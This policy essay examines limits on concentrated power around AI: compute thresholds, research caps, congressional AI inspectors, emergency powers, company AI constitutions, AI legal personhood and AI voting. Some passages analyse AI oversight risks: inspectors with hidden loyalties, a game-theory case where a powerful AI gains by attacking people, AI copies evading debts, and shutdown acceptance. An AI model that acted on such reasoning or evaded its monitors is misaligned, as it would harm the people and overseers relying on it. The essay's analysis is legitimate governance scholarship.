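American antitrust law is not a hard limit, because a company may legally have a monopoly if it won its customers by being better. The government has to prove that the company excluded competitors unfairly, which takes years. The Justice Department sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. By the end of 2006, one of the seven regional companies created by the break-up had bought three of the others and AT&T itself. Nearly four years passed between the government's lawsuit against Google and the 2024 ruling that the company's search monopoly was illegal. The judge then declined to break the company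 up.

Banking has something closer to a hard limit. Since 1994 American law has generally barred a bank from buying another if the combined bank would hold more than 10 percent of the country's deposits. Regulators do not have to prove wrongdoing. But the rule doesn't stop a bank from growing by attracting customers, and it makes an exception for buying failing banks. JPMorgan Chase already held more than 10 percent when it bought First Republic, a failed bank, in 2023.

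Another method is to forbid a company from owning two businesses that together would give it too much power. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway with its own coal mines could overcharge rival mines. A similar law could bar companies that rent out computing capacity from owning AI developers. But in 1909 the Supreme Court let railways carry coal from mining companies in which they only held shares. After OpenAI restructured in 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it, so a ban on majority ownership would not have affected Microsoft.

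Officials can also misuse the power to break up companies. In a recorded White House conversation in 1971, President Nixon said that the threat of an antitrust suit might influence the television networks more than an actual suit. A fixed ceiling on market share gives a president less to bargain with, though someone still has to decide which companies count as competitors when calculating that share.

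### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵. None of these laws bans models above its threshold. A hard limit on training computation would become less effective over time, as these thresholds do, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

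Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability. They combined results from 38 tests into one capability score, *C*, and related it to the number of training operations, *F*, using the formula *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*. The value of *k* measures how much extra computing helps, and *b* rises as algorithms improve. They estimated that *k* was 0.168 and that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computing needed for a given capability therefore falls about sixfold each year (*e* to the power of 0.297/0.168).

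The estimate of *k* comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave quite different values. The annual improvement could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold.

| Annual improvement | Operations needed now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Sixfold | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Fiftyfold | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² |

Limits on training computation become harder to enforce as AI training becomes more efficient. If one AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training with 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. After two years of sixfold annual improvements, about 800 chips could produce the same capability in the same time. Inspectors can find a data centre with 29,000 advanced chips fairly easily, but many organisations could own or rent 800.

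A law that relied only on the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would have missed important models it was presumably meant to cover. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This does not show that efficiency grew exactly sixfold, and Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded the threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

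Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At sixfold improvement a year, this would offset about 15 months of progress. A law could instead lower its threshold sixfold every year automatically. If the real improvement were fiftyfold a year, the threshold would still be about 70 times too high after two years. If there were no improvement, the law would cover many models too weak to matter.

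The disclosure also worries people who want international limits. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that one plan would let developers publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. That plan fails if clusters too small to monitor can also use them dangerously.

### Limits on a company's research

A threshold for each model also misses the rest of a company's computing. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026. In December, a California state senator introduced SB 27, which would limit the share of computing that the largest developers use for frontier research. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would cover companies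 that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a similar cap of 15 percent on research that makes AI more capable. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64 percent of its computing for this research. If its total computing quadrupled in a year, 15 percent of the new total would equal 60 percent of the old one, so under the cap the company would do almost as much research as before. Another quadrupling would let the research grow again. Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would delay AI's rapid self-improvement by about a year, which they consider too short to solve the problem.

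Companies could call capability research "safety research" or hide it among work for customers. Under the proposal, companies would therefore log every job, and an independent auditor would check the logs. Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic version would not be reliable enough if companies tried hard to cheat, but they think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. This measure accounts for better algorithms, but only those that improve the first stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later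 stage in which models practise tasks. Developers could also manipulate the measure, according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely capable.

Time may be easier to measure. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Michael Parekh's newsletter contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require. An auditor would still need access to the company's internal records to know whether it had waited. Anthropic can also drop its own promise, so only a legal requirement would be a hard limit.

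### Equal compute for Congress and the president

In *Rapid fire governance*, a chapter of *Liberty by Design*, Jordan Fisher proposes that the law guarantee Congress as much total computing power as the executive branch, along with equally capable AI models. Congress would use AI inspectors to read all the inputs, outputs and reasoning of the executive's AI agents. If the inspectors found unconstitutional behaviour, Congress could quickly suspend payments for the executive's computing.

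This would be a large change. The executive branch has roughly two million civilian employees and the legislative branch about 30,000, so Congress now depends heavily on the executive to report on itself. AI inspectors could replace some of the human whistleblowers who would be lost to automation.

The executive could avoid the limit by using contractors. Suppose each branch has a million chips, and a defence company runs another million for the Pentagon. The official totals are equal, but the executive can use twice as much computing as Congress. The law would have to count computing by purpose as well as by owner, including in secret programmes.

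Equal computing also does not guarantee that Congress will want to use it. If the president's party controls Congress, its leaders may ignore what the inspectors find. Giving the minority party control of some inspectors would help.

Congress could also abuse the power to suspend payments. A majority might threaten to turn off air-traffic control to win an unrelated budget dispute. And if the executive already owned its data centres, its systems might keep running for months after payments stopped. A safer rule would let Congress suspend one system at a time, for stated reasons, with a court reviewing each suspension within days.

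Fisher recognises that the inspectors might have hidden loyalties. He would have several independently developed AI systems audit one another, starting while people still do much of the work of building AI and can report tampering. He also wants every citizen to have a guaranteed compute budget that they cannot sell permanently, just as people cannot sell themselves into slavery. That would give citizens some power of their own, though compute is much easier to take away than the ability to think, because a data-centre operator can cut it off.

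### Bans on particular uses

Some uses may be dangerous enough to ban no matter who is responsible for them. The record of weapons bans suggests that inspection matters a great deal. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who by 2023 had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles its members had declared, although Syria had used chemical weapons after joining.

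AI uses are harder to inspect than chemical stockpiles because the same model can sort hospital records or lists of dissidents. Inspectors would have to see what users asked the model to do, and a government that wanted to break the ban would have reason to hide that. Courts could help by hearing lawsuits from people who suspect illegal surveillance, and by appointing someone to examine the records on their behalf.

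Even a government can struggle to carry out its own ban. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes how the US military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the government had banned Anthropic's models, because Claude was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. The article argues that legislatures, treaties and the public should decide whether AI may identify bombing targets, and that the answer should not depend on one chief executive's courage.

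### Why a company's own constitution cannot bind it

In a public document it calls Claude's constitution, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, seize illegitimate power. The political economist Andrew Hall (2026), in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, praises the document's content but argues that it lacks what makes a real constitution binding. Anthropic alone writes, interprets and applies the rules, and it can change them at any time. It could also retrain Claude to regard anything Anthropic does as ethical.

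Hall compares Anthropic with Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who favoured religious tolerance and abolished torture. Frederick's successors did not have to share his values. Anthropic's leadership could also change, and investors could pressure the company to relax its principles.

As a first step, Hall suggests an outside board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to safety tests and internal discussions. The board, or employees through a petition, could delay a model's release by 90 days. Anthropic could not dismiss the board or change its contract alone.

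Formal powers may not be enough. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. An outside board would need public support, or a court willing to enforce its contract, to delay a popular and profitable model.

In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall accepts that companies rarely give up real power unless it helps them avoid worse regulation, gives them an advantage over competitors or satisfies strong public demand. He doubts that any of these pressures is strong enough alone today. But a company could promise to accept outside control once its main competitors did the same.

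Government enforcement is also risky. Lawfare warns that governments may try to rewrite AI constitutions because these documents influence how models behave. A government that could dictate Claude's values might use Claude to spread its own opinions. A legislature could reduce this risk by prohibiting a few things for all models and letting companies write the rest of their constitutions.

### Emergency powers that expire

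Between about 500 and 202 BC, the Roman Republic appointed dozens of dictators to deal with wars and other crises. Each had a stated task and at most six months to complete it. According to the historian Livy, Cincinnatus resigned on his sixteenth day in 458 BC. But Sulla became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

Lucas Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, has designed a modern version called the Cincinnatus Token. Two oversight bodies would have to approve an emergency by a two-thirds vote. A computer network would then choose one person or AI system at random from a list of 7 to 20 vetted candidates and issue the winner a cryptographic key that works for 72 hours. The holder could not extend the time or change the constitution, and all their orders would go on a permanent public record. An inquiry would begin within a day of the key's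 expiry.

Machiavelli wrote that Roman dictators stayed within their limits because their terms were short, their powers were restricted and the Roman people were not corrupt. Assis cites him to argue that structure, not virtue, made the dictatorship safe, which leaves out the third reason. The time limit depended on what armed people would do when it ran out. By the time Sulla became dictator, many soldiers relied on their general for land and money, and Sulla had already marched on Rome with his army.

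A cryptographic key has the same weakness. Machines that check the key will stop obeying its holder after 72 hours, but soldiers and machines that do not check it might continue to obey. The holder could use those 72 hours to replace the people who run the network. An automated army would make this easier.

Assis would make everyone who votes to declare an emergency give up their official roles until the outcome is clear, so that people are reluctant to declare one. This could weaken the inquiry, because one of the two voting bodies has to conduct it. If 67 of that body's 100 members voted for the emergency, only the other 33 would remain to judge it, unless substitutes took the empty seats.

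Assis would also block any action that officials could not later reverse at a reasonable cost. That rule would prevent much harm, but it would also rule out responses such as destroying a data centre to stop a dangerous AI system. Assis acknowledges that nobody has worked out what should count as an emergency and that no government could use the system today.

Emergencies often last longer than 72 hours, so a workable law has to allow some renewals. Under the US National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years. South Africa's constitution lets an ordinary majority in parliament extend an emergency once, but requires 60 percent for each later extension. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman would raise the requirement further, to 70 and then 80 percent, so that a minority could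 end the emergency even if the president's party wanted it to continue.

### Growth, rivalry and property

Limits on wealth and computing could slow economic growth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators keep about 2 percent of the value their innovations create. If a €10 million ceiling on wealth led an entrepreneur to retire early, other people could therefore lose far more than she did. Robeyns replies that many people work for reasons other than money, and that political equality is worth some loss of output. Nobody knows how large the loss would be, because no modern economy has tried such a ceiling.

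Compute limits can also burden the wrong companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that the former White House AI adviser argued a lower threshold would hurt smaller developers and help richer ones. SB 27's additional test of $1 billion in research spending is a reasonable answer because it would exempt small companies however much computing they used for one model.

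Hall argues that limits can help growth. After 1688, the English king could no longer change taxes or the terms of loans without Parliament, so lenders trusted the government more. The interest rate it paid fell from about 14 percent in the early 1690s to about 3 percent in the 1730s. This example supports dividing power between institutions, but offers little support for a ceiling on computing, since nobody limited how much England could borrow or build.

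Rivalry between countries is a more serious objection to compute ceilings. Fisher warns that if the United States only slowed AI down, it would lose the race to China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports slowing down but rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) adds that a country that paused might have to resume from a worse position.

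Countries can sometimes agree to shared limits. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that capped the total tonnage of their battleships. Battleships were hard to hide, and the treaty largely stopped the race to build them for more than a decade. But the countries competed to build cruisers instead, which the treaty did not limit in number, and Japan left at the end of 1936. A cap on large AI training runs might likewise push countries towards better algorithms and smaller clusters, which are much harder to count than ships.

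Rivalry between countries is a weaker objection to limits that only divide power. Giving Congress equal compute or setting an expiry date on emergency powers would not require a country to have less AI than its rivals. Fisher wants the United States to automate its government and military quickly while strengthening the checks on them.

Critics also argue that hard limits violate property rights. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a million basketball fans each paying 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick asked what right the state has to take the money if everyone paid willingly. The argument has some force against taking wealth simply because it is unequal. But fans who buy a ticket do not agree to give the player more influence over their laws. Robeyns's democratic argument is about that influence, so it can apply even to someone who earned all their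 money fairly.

Break-ups interfere less with property than wealth ceilings do. When Standard Oil split up, its shareholders received shares in each of the new companies. John D. Rockefeller kept a large stake in all of them and became richer as their value rose, so the break-up did little at first to limit his own power.

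## How could AI systems be given a place in a democracy?

A constitution could define the role of AI systems in government, including their powers, duties and limits. This approach is called explicit non-human governance, and few governments have tried it. Albania's prime minister called the AI system Diella a minister, but the Constitutional Court treated it as a program without legal capacity.

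Proposals differ mainly in how much standing they would give AI systems.

| Standing | What an AI system could do | Who would answer for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated tool | What its maker and user may lawfully have it do | The maker or user |
| Recognised centre of power | The same, under special checks | The maker or user, with independent bodies watching |
| Holder of private-law rights and duties | Own property, make contracts, sue and be sued | The system itself, from its own property |
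| Voter | Help choose the government | Nobody, since voters are not liable for how they vote |

A country could stop at any of these levels. Companies, for example, have owned property and made contracts for centuries without gaining a vote in national elections.

### Checks on AI as a centre of power

Most existing law treats AI as a tool and fits it into an older category. The EU's AI Act, for example, borrows heavily from product-safety law. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues compare this with how American law treats Bitcoin, as property for tax purposes and as a commodity for some financial regulators. They think AI also needs rules about power, because a system that passes a safety inspection may still make a large share of a city's decisions. Treating AI as a centre of power doesn't require making it a legal person.

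Suppose a city wants an AI system to allocate its social housing. Under some proposals for democratic control of AI, the city would first publish an assessment of the likely effects, and residents could veto the project. Housing officers could override the system, and its authority would lapse after a fixed period unless the council renewed it. Whoever ran it would have a duty to act in the applicants' interests. An independent body could demand its records and punish abuses. The city could choose among competing systems, including public ones, so it would not depend on a single company. The law could also bar AI from some decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims.

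Several of these checks could fail in practice. An officer with 200 cases a day will rarely override the system, especially if her manager blames her for every exception that goes wrong. After five years, the staff who knew how to allocate housing by hand may have left, and the council would have to renew the system. A ban on AI sentencing would not have covered COMPAS, which only advised the judge.

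Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues model the duty to applicants on the duty of company directors, but the duty to applicants is also harder to define. Shareholders mostly want the same thing, a more valuable company, while two families applying for the same flat have conflicting interests. The same writers also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall.

All these measures put duties on people and organisations, so a legislature could adopt them while still calling AI a tool. This is an advantage because citizens could keep the final say without first settling what kind of thing an AI system is.

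### Contracts, property and lawsuits

The next level would make AI systems legal persons for some purposes. According to the law article *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026), the dominant theory of legal personhood is that a person is anything with legal rights or duties. A rival theory treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that can be granted or imposed separately. An infant can own property and sue through a guardian, but prosecutors cannot charge her with a crime. American courts punished enslaved people for crimes while denying them most of the law's protection. A legislature could therefore let an AI system own property without giving it a right to vote, or make it liable for damage without letting it sue. The history of slavery is a reason to be wary of imposing duties without rights on anything that might be able to suffer.

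Goldstein and Salib see no need to give an AI system the right to own property and make contracts when it faithfully serves a person. If the system commits fraud, a court can fine its owner, so the system will avoid fraud to protect the owner's interests. This doesn't work for a system with its own goals, which may not care what happens to the owner. Goldstein and Salib would give such a system these rights so that it has something to lose.

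Their earlier article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) uses game theory to argue that these rights would also make conflict less likely. Suppose people and an AI system each get 3 points if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 points and the other gets nothing. If both attack, they get 1 each. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other side does, although both would prefer peace. Now suppose enforceable contracts let them trade, and future trade is worth another 5 points to each. Peace is then worth 8 points to each side, compared with 4 for a successful attack.

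Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 point instead of none. An AI system that could seize something worth 20 points would also do better by attacking, since trade would give it only 5. Private rights therefore offer the least protection against the most powerful systems, which people have most reason to fear.

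Courts would also have to know which AI system they were dealing with. An agent that owed $1 million could copy itself, move its business to the copy and leave the debt behind. Goldstein and Salib recognise that the law would need ways to tell AI systems apart, police them and protect them from abuse.

AI systems that owned property could gain political influence even without a vote. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, American companies have been free to spend unlimited sums on independent political advertising. An AI system with its own money might claim the same freedom. A legislature that let AI systems own property would therefore be wise to restrict their political spending at the same time.

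### Why copying breaks equal votes

Giving everyone an equal vote works partly because nobody can create voters quickly. Raising a child to voting age takes many years, and the child may then vote differently from the parents. But someone with enough computing capacity could copy an AI system in minutes, and every copy would start with the same opinions.

If each copy of an AI system had a vote, someone who ran 10 million copies alongside 10 million human voters would cast half the votes. If each copy used 10 cents of computing to read the ballot and choose, those votes would cost $1 million. Public First spent about 15 times as much supporting Alex Bores, who lost his primary.

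Something similar has already happened on a small scale with companies. Newark, Delaware, let companies that owned property there vote in local referendums. In 2018 a property manager who controlled many companies legally cast 31 votes. Newark later changed its rules.

Goldstein and Salib point out that buying votes in this way would also undermine the vote as a commitment device. The poor have little reason to trust a promise of redistribution if a rich opponent can outvote them by renting a data centre.

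### Excluding, varying and limiting AI voters

One proposed remedy is to exclude AI systems that serve a particular person or company, because such a system would only duplicate the vote of whoever it serves. But it is hard to prove whom a system serves. Developers can hide this, and checking by comparing the system's ballots with its owner's would mean giving up the secret ballot for both.

Another remedy is to limit how many copies of an AI system anyone may make. This would require a register of AI systems and inspections of the computers that run them, and it would become harder to enforce as the systems needed less computing power.

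The law could instead require copies to differ randomly in their political values. That would stop one owner from creating millions of identical voters, but somebody would have to choose the range of values. If the values matched those of the human population, the AI votes would on average repeat the human result and add little. Otherwise, the officials who set the range could tilt every election. Goldstein and Salib also suggest installing basic liberal values in every new AI system, though few people would accept a government that did this to human voters.

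### Capping the AI share of the vote

The remaining remedy is to limit AI systems' votes to a fixed fraction of the total, however many systems exist. Goldstein and Salib do not name a fraction. If it were 10 percent and 10 million people voted, all the AI votes together would count as about 1.11 million. A party that won every AI vote would then need only 4,444,445 human votes, just over 44.4 percent, to beat an opponent with the other 5,555,555.

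If AI votes make up a share *c* of the total and all go to one side, that side needs more than (0.5 − *c*)/(1 − *c*) of the human vote to win a majority. It needs considerably more if the AI votes are divided.

| AI share of the total | Human vote needed if AI votes are united | Human vote needed if AI votes split 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 49.9% |
| 10% | 44.4% | 48.9% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 47.5% |
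| One-third | 25% | 45% |
| Half | Almost none | 40% |

Even with 10 percent of the votes, a united AI bloc could swing a two-way race to a party that won just over 44.4 percent of the human vote and so lost among humans by 11 percentage points. No US presidential candidate since 1984 has won the national popular vote by that much, so a bloc that size could have reversed the popular vote in every election since then.

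A cap on the AI share of the vote keeps AI voters from outnumbering humans, but one company's copies could still outvote all the other AI systems. If the cap were 10 percent and one company ran 90 million of the 100 million registered copies, it would control nine-tenths of the AI share, or 9 percent of the whole vote. The cap would therefore work best together with a limit on copying.

Goldstein and Salib think many of these rules would need to be entrenched, so that an ordinary majority could not change them. Otherwise a party that expected to win the AI vote could raise the cap as soon as it took office. The US Constitution protects smaller states in a similar way, since no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. People would have to entrench the cap before the first AI system voted, because afterwards AI voters would help decide how much their own votes counted.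 Letting only a large majority of human voters change the cap would be safer than making it permanent, in case the original number turned out to be wrong.

### What would give an AI system a claim to vote?

These safeguards are worthwhile only if there is a good reason to let AI systems vote. The best reason would be that they might have interests, meaning that their lives could go well or badly. There is little evidence that they do now. Rost writes in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But a survey of 582 AI researchers found a median estimate of a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Anthropic describes the moral status of its own model as "deeply uncertain".

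Having interests would not by itself entitle AI systems to take part in democratic decisions. Children have interests but cannot vote, and adults are supposed to take account of those interests. Miller argues that, for people affected by a decision, a claim to have their interests weighed is different from a claim to take part in making it.

The cap would also be much harder to defend if AI systems had interests. If 100 million AI systems could suffer and 10 million people held 90 percent of the votes, the arrangement would look like many earlier ones in which a minority ruled for its own benefit. If the systems could not suffer, a cap would be easy to justify, but there would be little reason to give them votes. The problem is easier to avoid than to solve, since a country could restrict the creation of systems that might have interests until it knew how it would treat them.

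Being subject to the law is another possible basis for inclusion. The law now applies to the people who make and use AI systems, not to the systems themselves. Giving AI systems duties under private law would change that, and a system that could be sued might then have a claim to a say in the law. But companies are subject to the law too, and Miller's argument for this basis was about how the law affects a person's whole life. A court order can affect an AI system in that way only if the system has a life that can go better or worse, which again depends on whether it has interests.

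The case from competence is weaker. In *The Artificial Voter*, Lebrun asks whether AI systems might meet the usual reasons for having a vote better than people do in some settings. They could read far more information, avoid some human biases and represent future generations. Lebrun argues that because people already trust AI in aviation safety and medical diagnosis, nobody should rule out AI voting in advance. But voters disagree about what the country's goals should be, whereas airline passengers all want to land safely. The argument also risks the expert/boss fallacy, which is to assume that expertise gives someone the right to rule. And if competence earned votes, it would be hard to explain why a system that knew more than the entire electorate should have only one.

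Lebrun also considers objections based on manipulation, equality, self-rule and accountability. Accountability is a particular problem for AI voters, because voters don't have to explain their choices to anyone and keep the right to vote for life. An AI adviser whose contract the government can cancel is much easier to hold accountable.

### Rivers, animals and companies

Some legal systems already give standing to things that cannot speak for themselves. In 1972 the legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed legal rights for forests, oceans and rivers. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, after a long campaign by the Māori communities for whom it is an ancestor. The government and the communities each nominate one of the two people who act on the river's behalf. Liebman reports that six countries have given nature some form of rights, along with about seven tribal nations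 and fifty municipalities in the United States. Most of these laws have barely been tested, and a federal court struck down one from Toledo, Ohio.

A guardian might similarly speak for an AI system in court or before a parliamentary committee. But an AI system, unlike the Whanganui, can be copied a million times, and its interests are harder to establish. A river's guardians can measure whether the water is clean. An AI system can describe its wishes fluently because it learned from human writing, and its developer influences what it says, so a guardian could not easily tell whether a request for more computing capacity expressed the system's interest or the company's.

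Animals are a closer comparison because many clearly have interests and show what they want. In *Zoopolis* (2011), the philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals should be citizens, with people who know them well helping to interpret their preferences. They would treat wild animals more like members of sovereign communities. Eva Meijer goes further in *When Animals Speak* (2019), arguing that animals already act politically, for example when geese keep returning to land from which people try to drive them. She wants people to develop ways of negotiating with animals.

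Both proposals rely on representatives rather than a vote for each animal. More than 25 billion chickens are alive at any time, so one vote per chicken would leave human voters far outnumbered, much as one vote per AI copy would. Representation avoids this problem because a single advocate can speak for any number of animals.

The evidence about AI systems is much weaker, however. A dog's limping and whining suggest pain because the dog shares our evolutionary history and isn't copying human descriptions of pain. A language model might describe pain in detail because it has read thousands of such descriptions. In April 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported structures inside a model that resemble emotions and influence its behaviour, but cautioned that this doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

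Britain has a modest form of representation for animals that might also suit AI, given this uncertainty. Its Animal Sentience Committee examines whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare when making policy, and ministers must respond to its reports in Parliament. Rost contrasts this with laws that settle in advance which animals they cover. The British law also lists the animals it covers, but ministers can add other invertebrates as the evidence changes. A similar committee on AI would not give AI systems power over anyone.

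A legal person can own things, sign contracts and pay damages without being conscious, as companies do. But a company's rights are mostly a convenient way to organise the rights of people. Its shareholders lose money if it fails, and its directors can go to prison if they use it to commit fraud. An AI system that owned itself would have no shareholders or directors, so the usual ways of controlling a company's conduct would not work.

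### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have rejected legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, bodies of water, plants, nonhuman animals or the weather, among other things. A 2026 Tennessee law specifies that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software or any type of machine. According to FastDemocracy, it passed by 26 votes to 6 and 93 to 2.

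Liebman explains that North Dakota's legislators removed the ban from the bill before passing it, leaving only a general definition of "person", though the state often appears on lists of those with bans. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after April 21. Most sponsors have been Republicans, though *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports a similar plan from a Democrat.

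The sponsors give very different reasons. In Idaho, they warned of orangutans with legal rights and brothels staffed by robots. In Ohio, they relied on the belief that humans bear God's image. In Oklahoma, they said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) includes attempts to run AI systems for public office among its concerns. In 2024, a man ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot make the decisions. Denying the chatbot personhood would not have kept him off the ballot, because the candidate was legally human.

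The best argument for these laws is that if an AI system could be a legal person, a company might blame it for an accident and leave the victims to sue a defendant with no money. Ohio's pending bill would bar AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The ban on leadership positions would also stop people from getting round the law by putting an AI system in charge of a company, which is a legal person.

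A legislature could make AI systems legal persons and still hold companies responsible for the harm those systems cause. Employers must often pay for harm that their employees cause at work, even though the employees are legal persons. The legislature could likewise allow an AI system to own property while requiring the company that deployed it to pay any damages the system could not.

Rost objects that these laws settle an open scientific question without setting a date or procedure for reviewing it. He suggests having them expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or having a finding by a body such as the National Academies trigger a review. He overstates the problem when he writes that the laws close the question permanently, because an ordinary majority can repeal them. But legislators seldom return to laws that cause no immediate trouble, and an expiry date would have few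 drawbacks.

The laws would also not affect most of the checks that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose. Utah defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of a person, and the proposed checks give AI systems neither.

### Microsoft's draft code

Some AI developers also oppose giving AI systems standing. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, thinks even moral consideration for AI is dangerous. In eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’*, he argues that it would feed delusions, exploit people's psychological weaknesses and complicate existing struggles for rights. People who believed an AI system had a right not to be shut down might campaign for laws to protect it.

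In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) says the code is meant to guide their development from 2027. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Suleyman described it as a constitution of sorts. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task if it can succeed only by working around the rules.

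Keeping the ability to shut AI systems down is hard to reconcile with giving them private-law rights. If a system owned property and could sue, shutting it down might destroy a business and give the business's creditors or the system itself a claim for damages. People would then hesitate to shut it down, perhaps when they most needed to. Goldstein and Salib would reply that a system with no rights has less reason to cooperate. That matters only if the system can resist, so the safety case for AI rights weakens as engineers get better at building systems that accept shutdown. The moral case would remain if the systems had interests.

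Human control of AI is also not necessarily democratic. A model that always obeys an authorised person would be useful to a president or chief executive who planned to seize power, unless the law limited what that person could order. Microsoft wrote the draft code and can change it, as Anthropic can change Claude's constitution. The code could keep Microsoft's models from gaining power of their own, but voters would still need a way to control Microsoft.

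## Can AI help citizens decide more and faster?

AI could let citizens take part in more decisions by doing some of the reading, writing and checking they have no time for. An AI system can draft a statement for a divided group, follow politics for one person, or inspect the government's work for the legislature. Researchers have tested drafting on thousands of people, though nobody in power had to act on the results. There is much less evidence about personal agents, and automated inspectors are still a proposal.

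### Drafting a statement that a divided group can accept

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a drafting system called the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a program counted the predicted rankings as votes to pick the best drafts. The members then ranked these drafts themselves and criticised the winner. The system used their criticisms to write new drafts, which the members also ranked. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

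The result depends partly on how the program counts people's preferences. Suppose 60 of 100 people favour a compromise and 40 favour a stricter statement. If the model drafts two nearly identical compromises and only first choices count, the 60 might split 30–30, and the stricter statement would win with 40. The Habermas Machine uses a counting rule that prevents this. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a different rule could give minorities more weight. Choosing the rule is therefore a political decision.

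### What the experiments measured

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator. The mediator was a randomly chosen group member whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries.

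Criticism from participants helped the machine improve its statements. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64 and 68 percent of the time. To test whether they simply liked whatever they had worked on longer, the researchers also had the machine revise statements without giving it the criticisms. Participants ranked these revisions lower than the ones informed by criticism.

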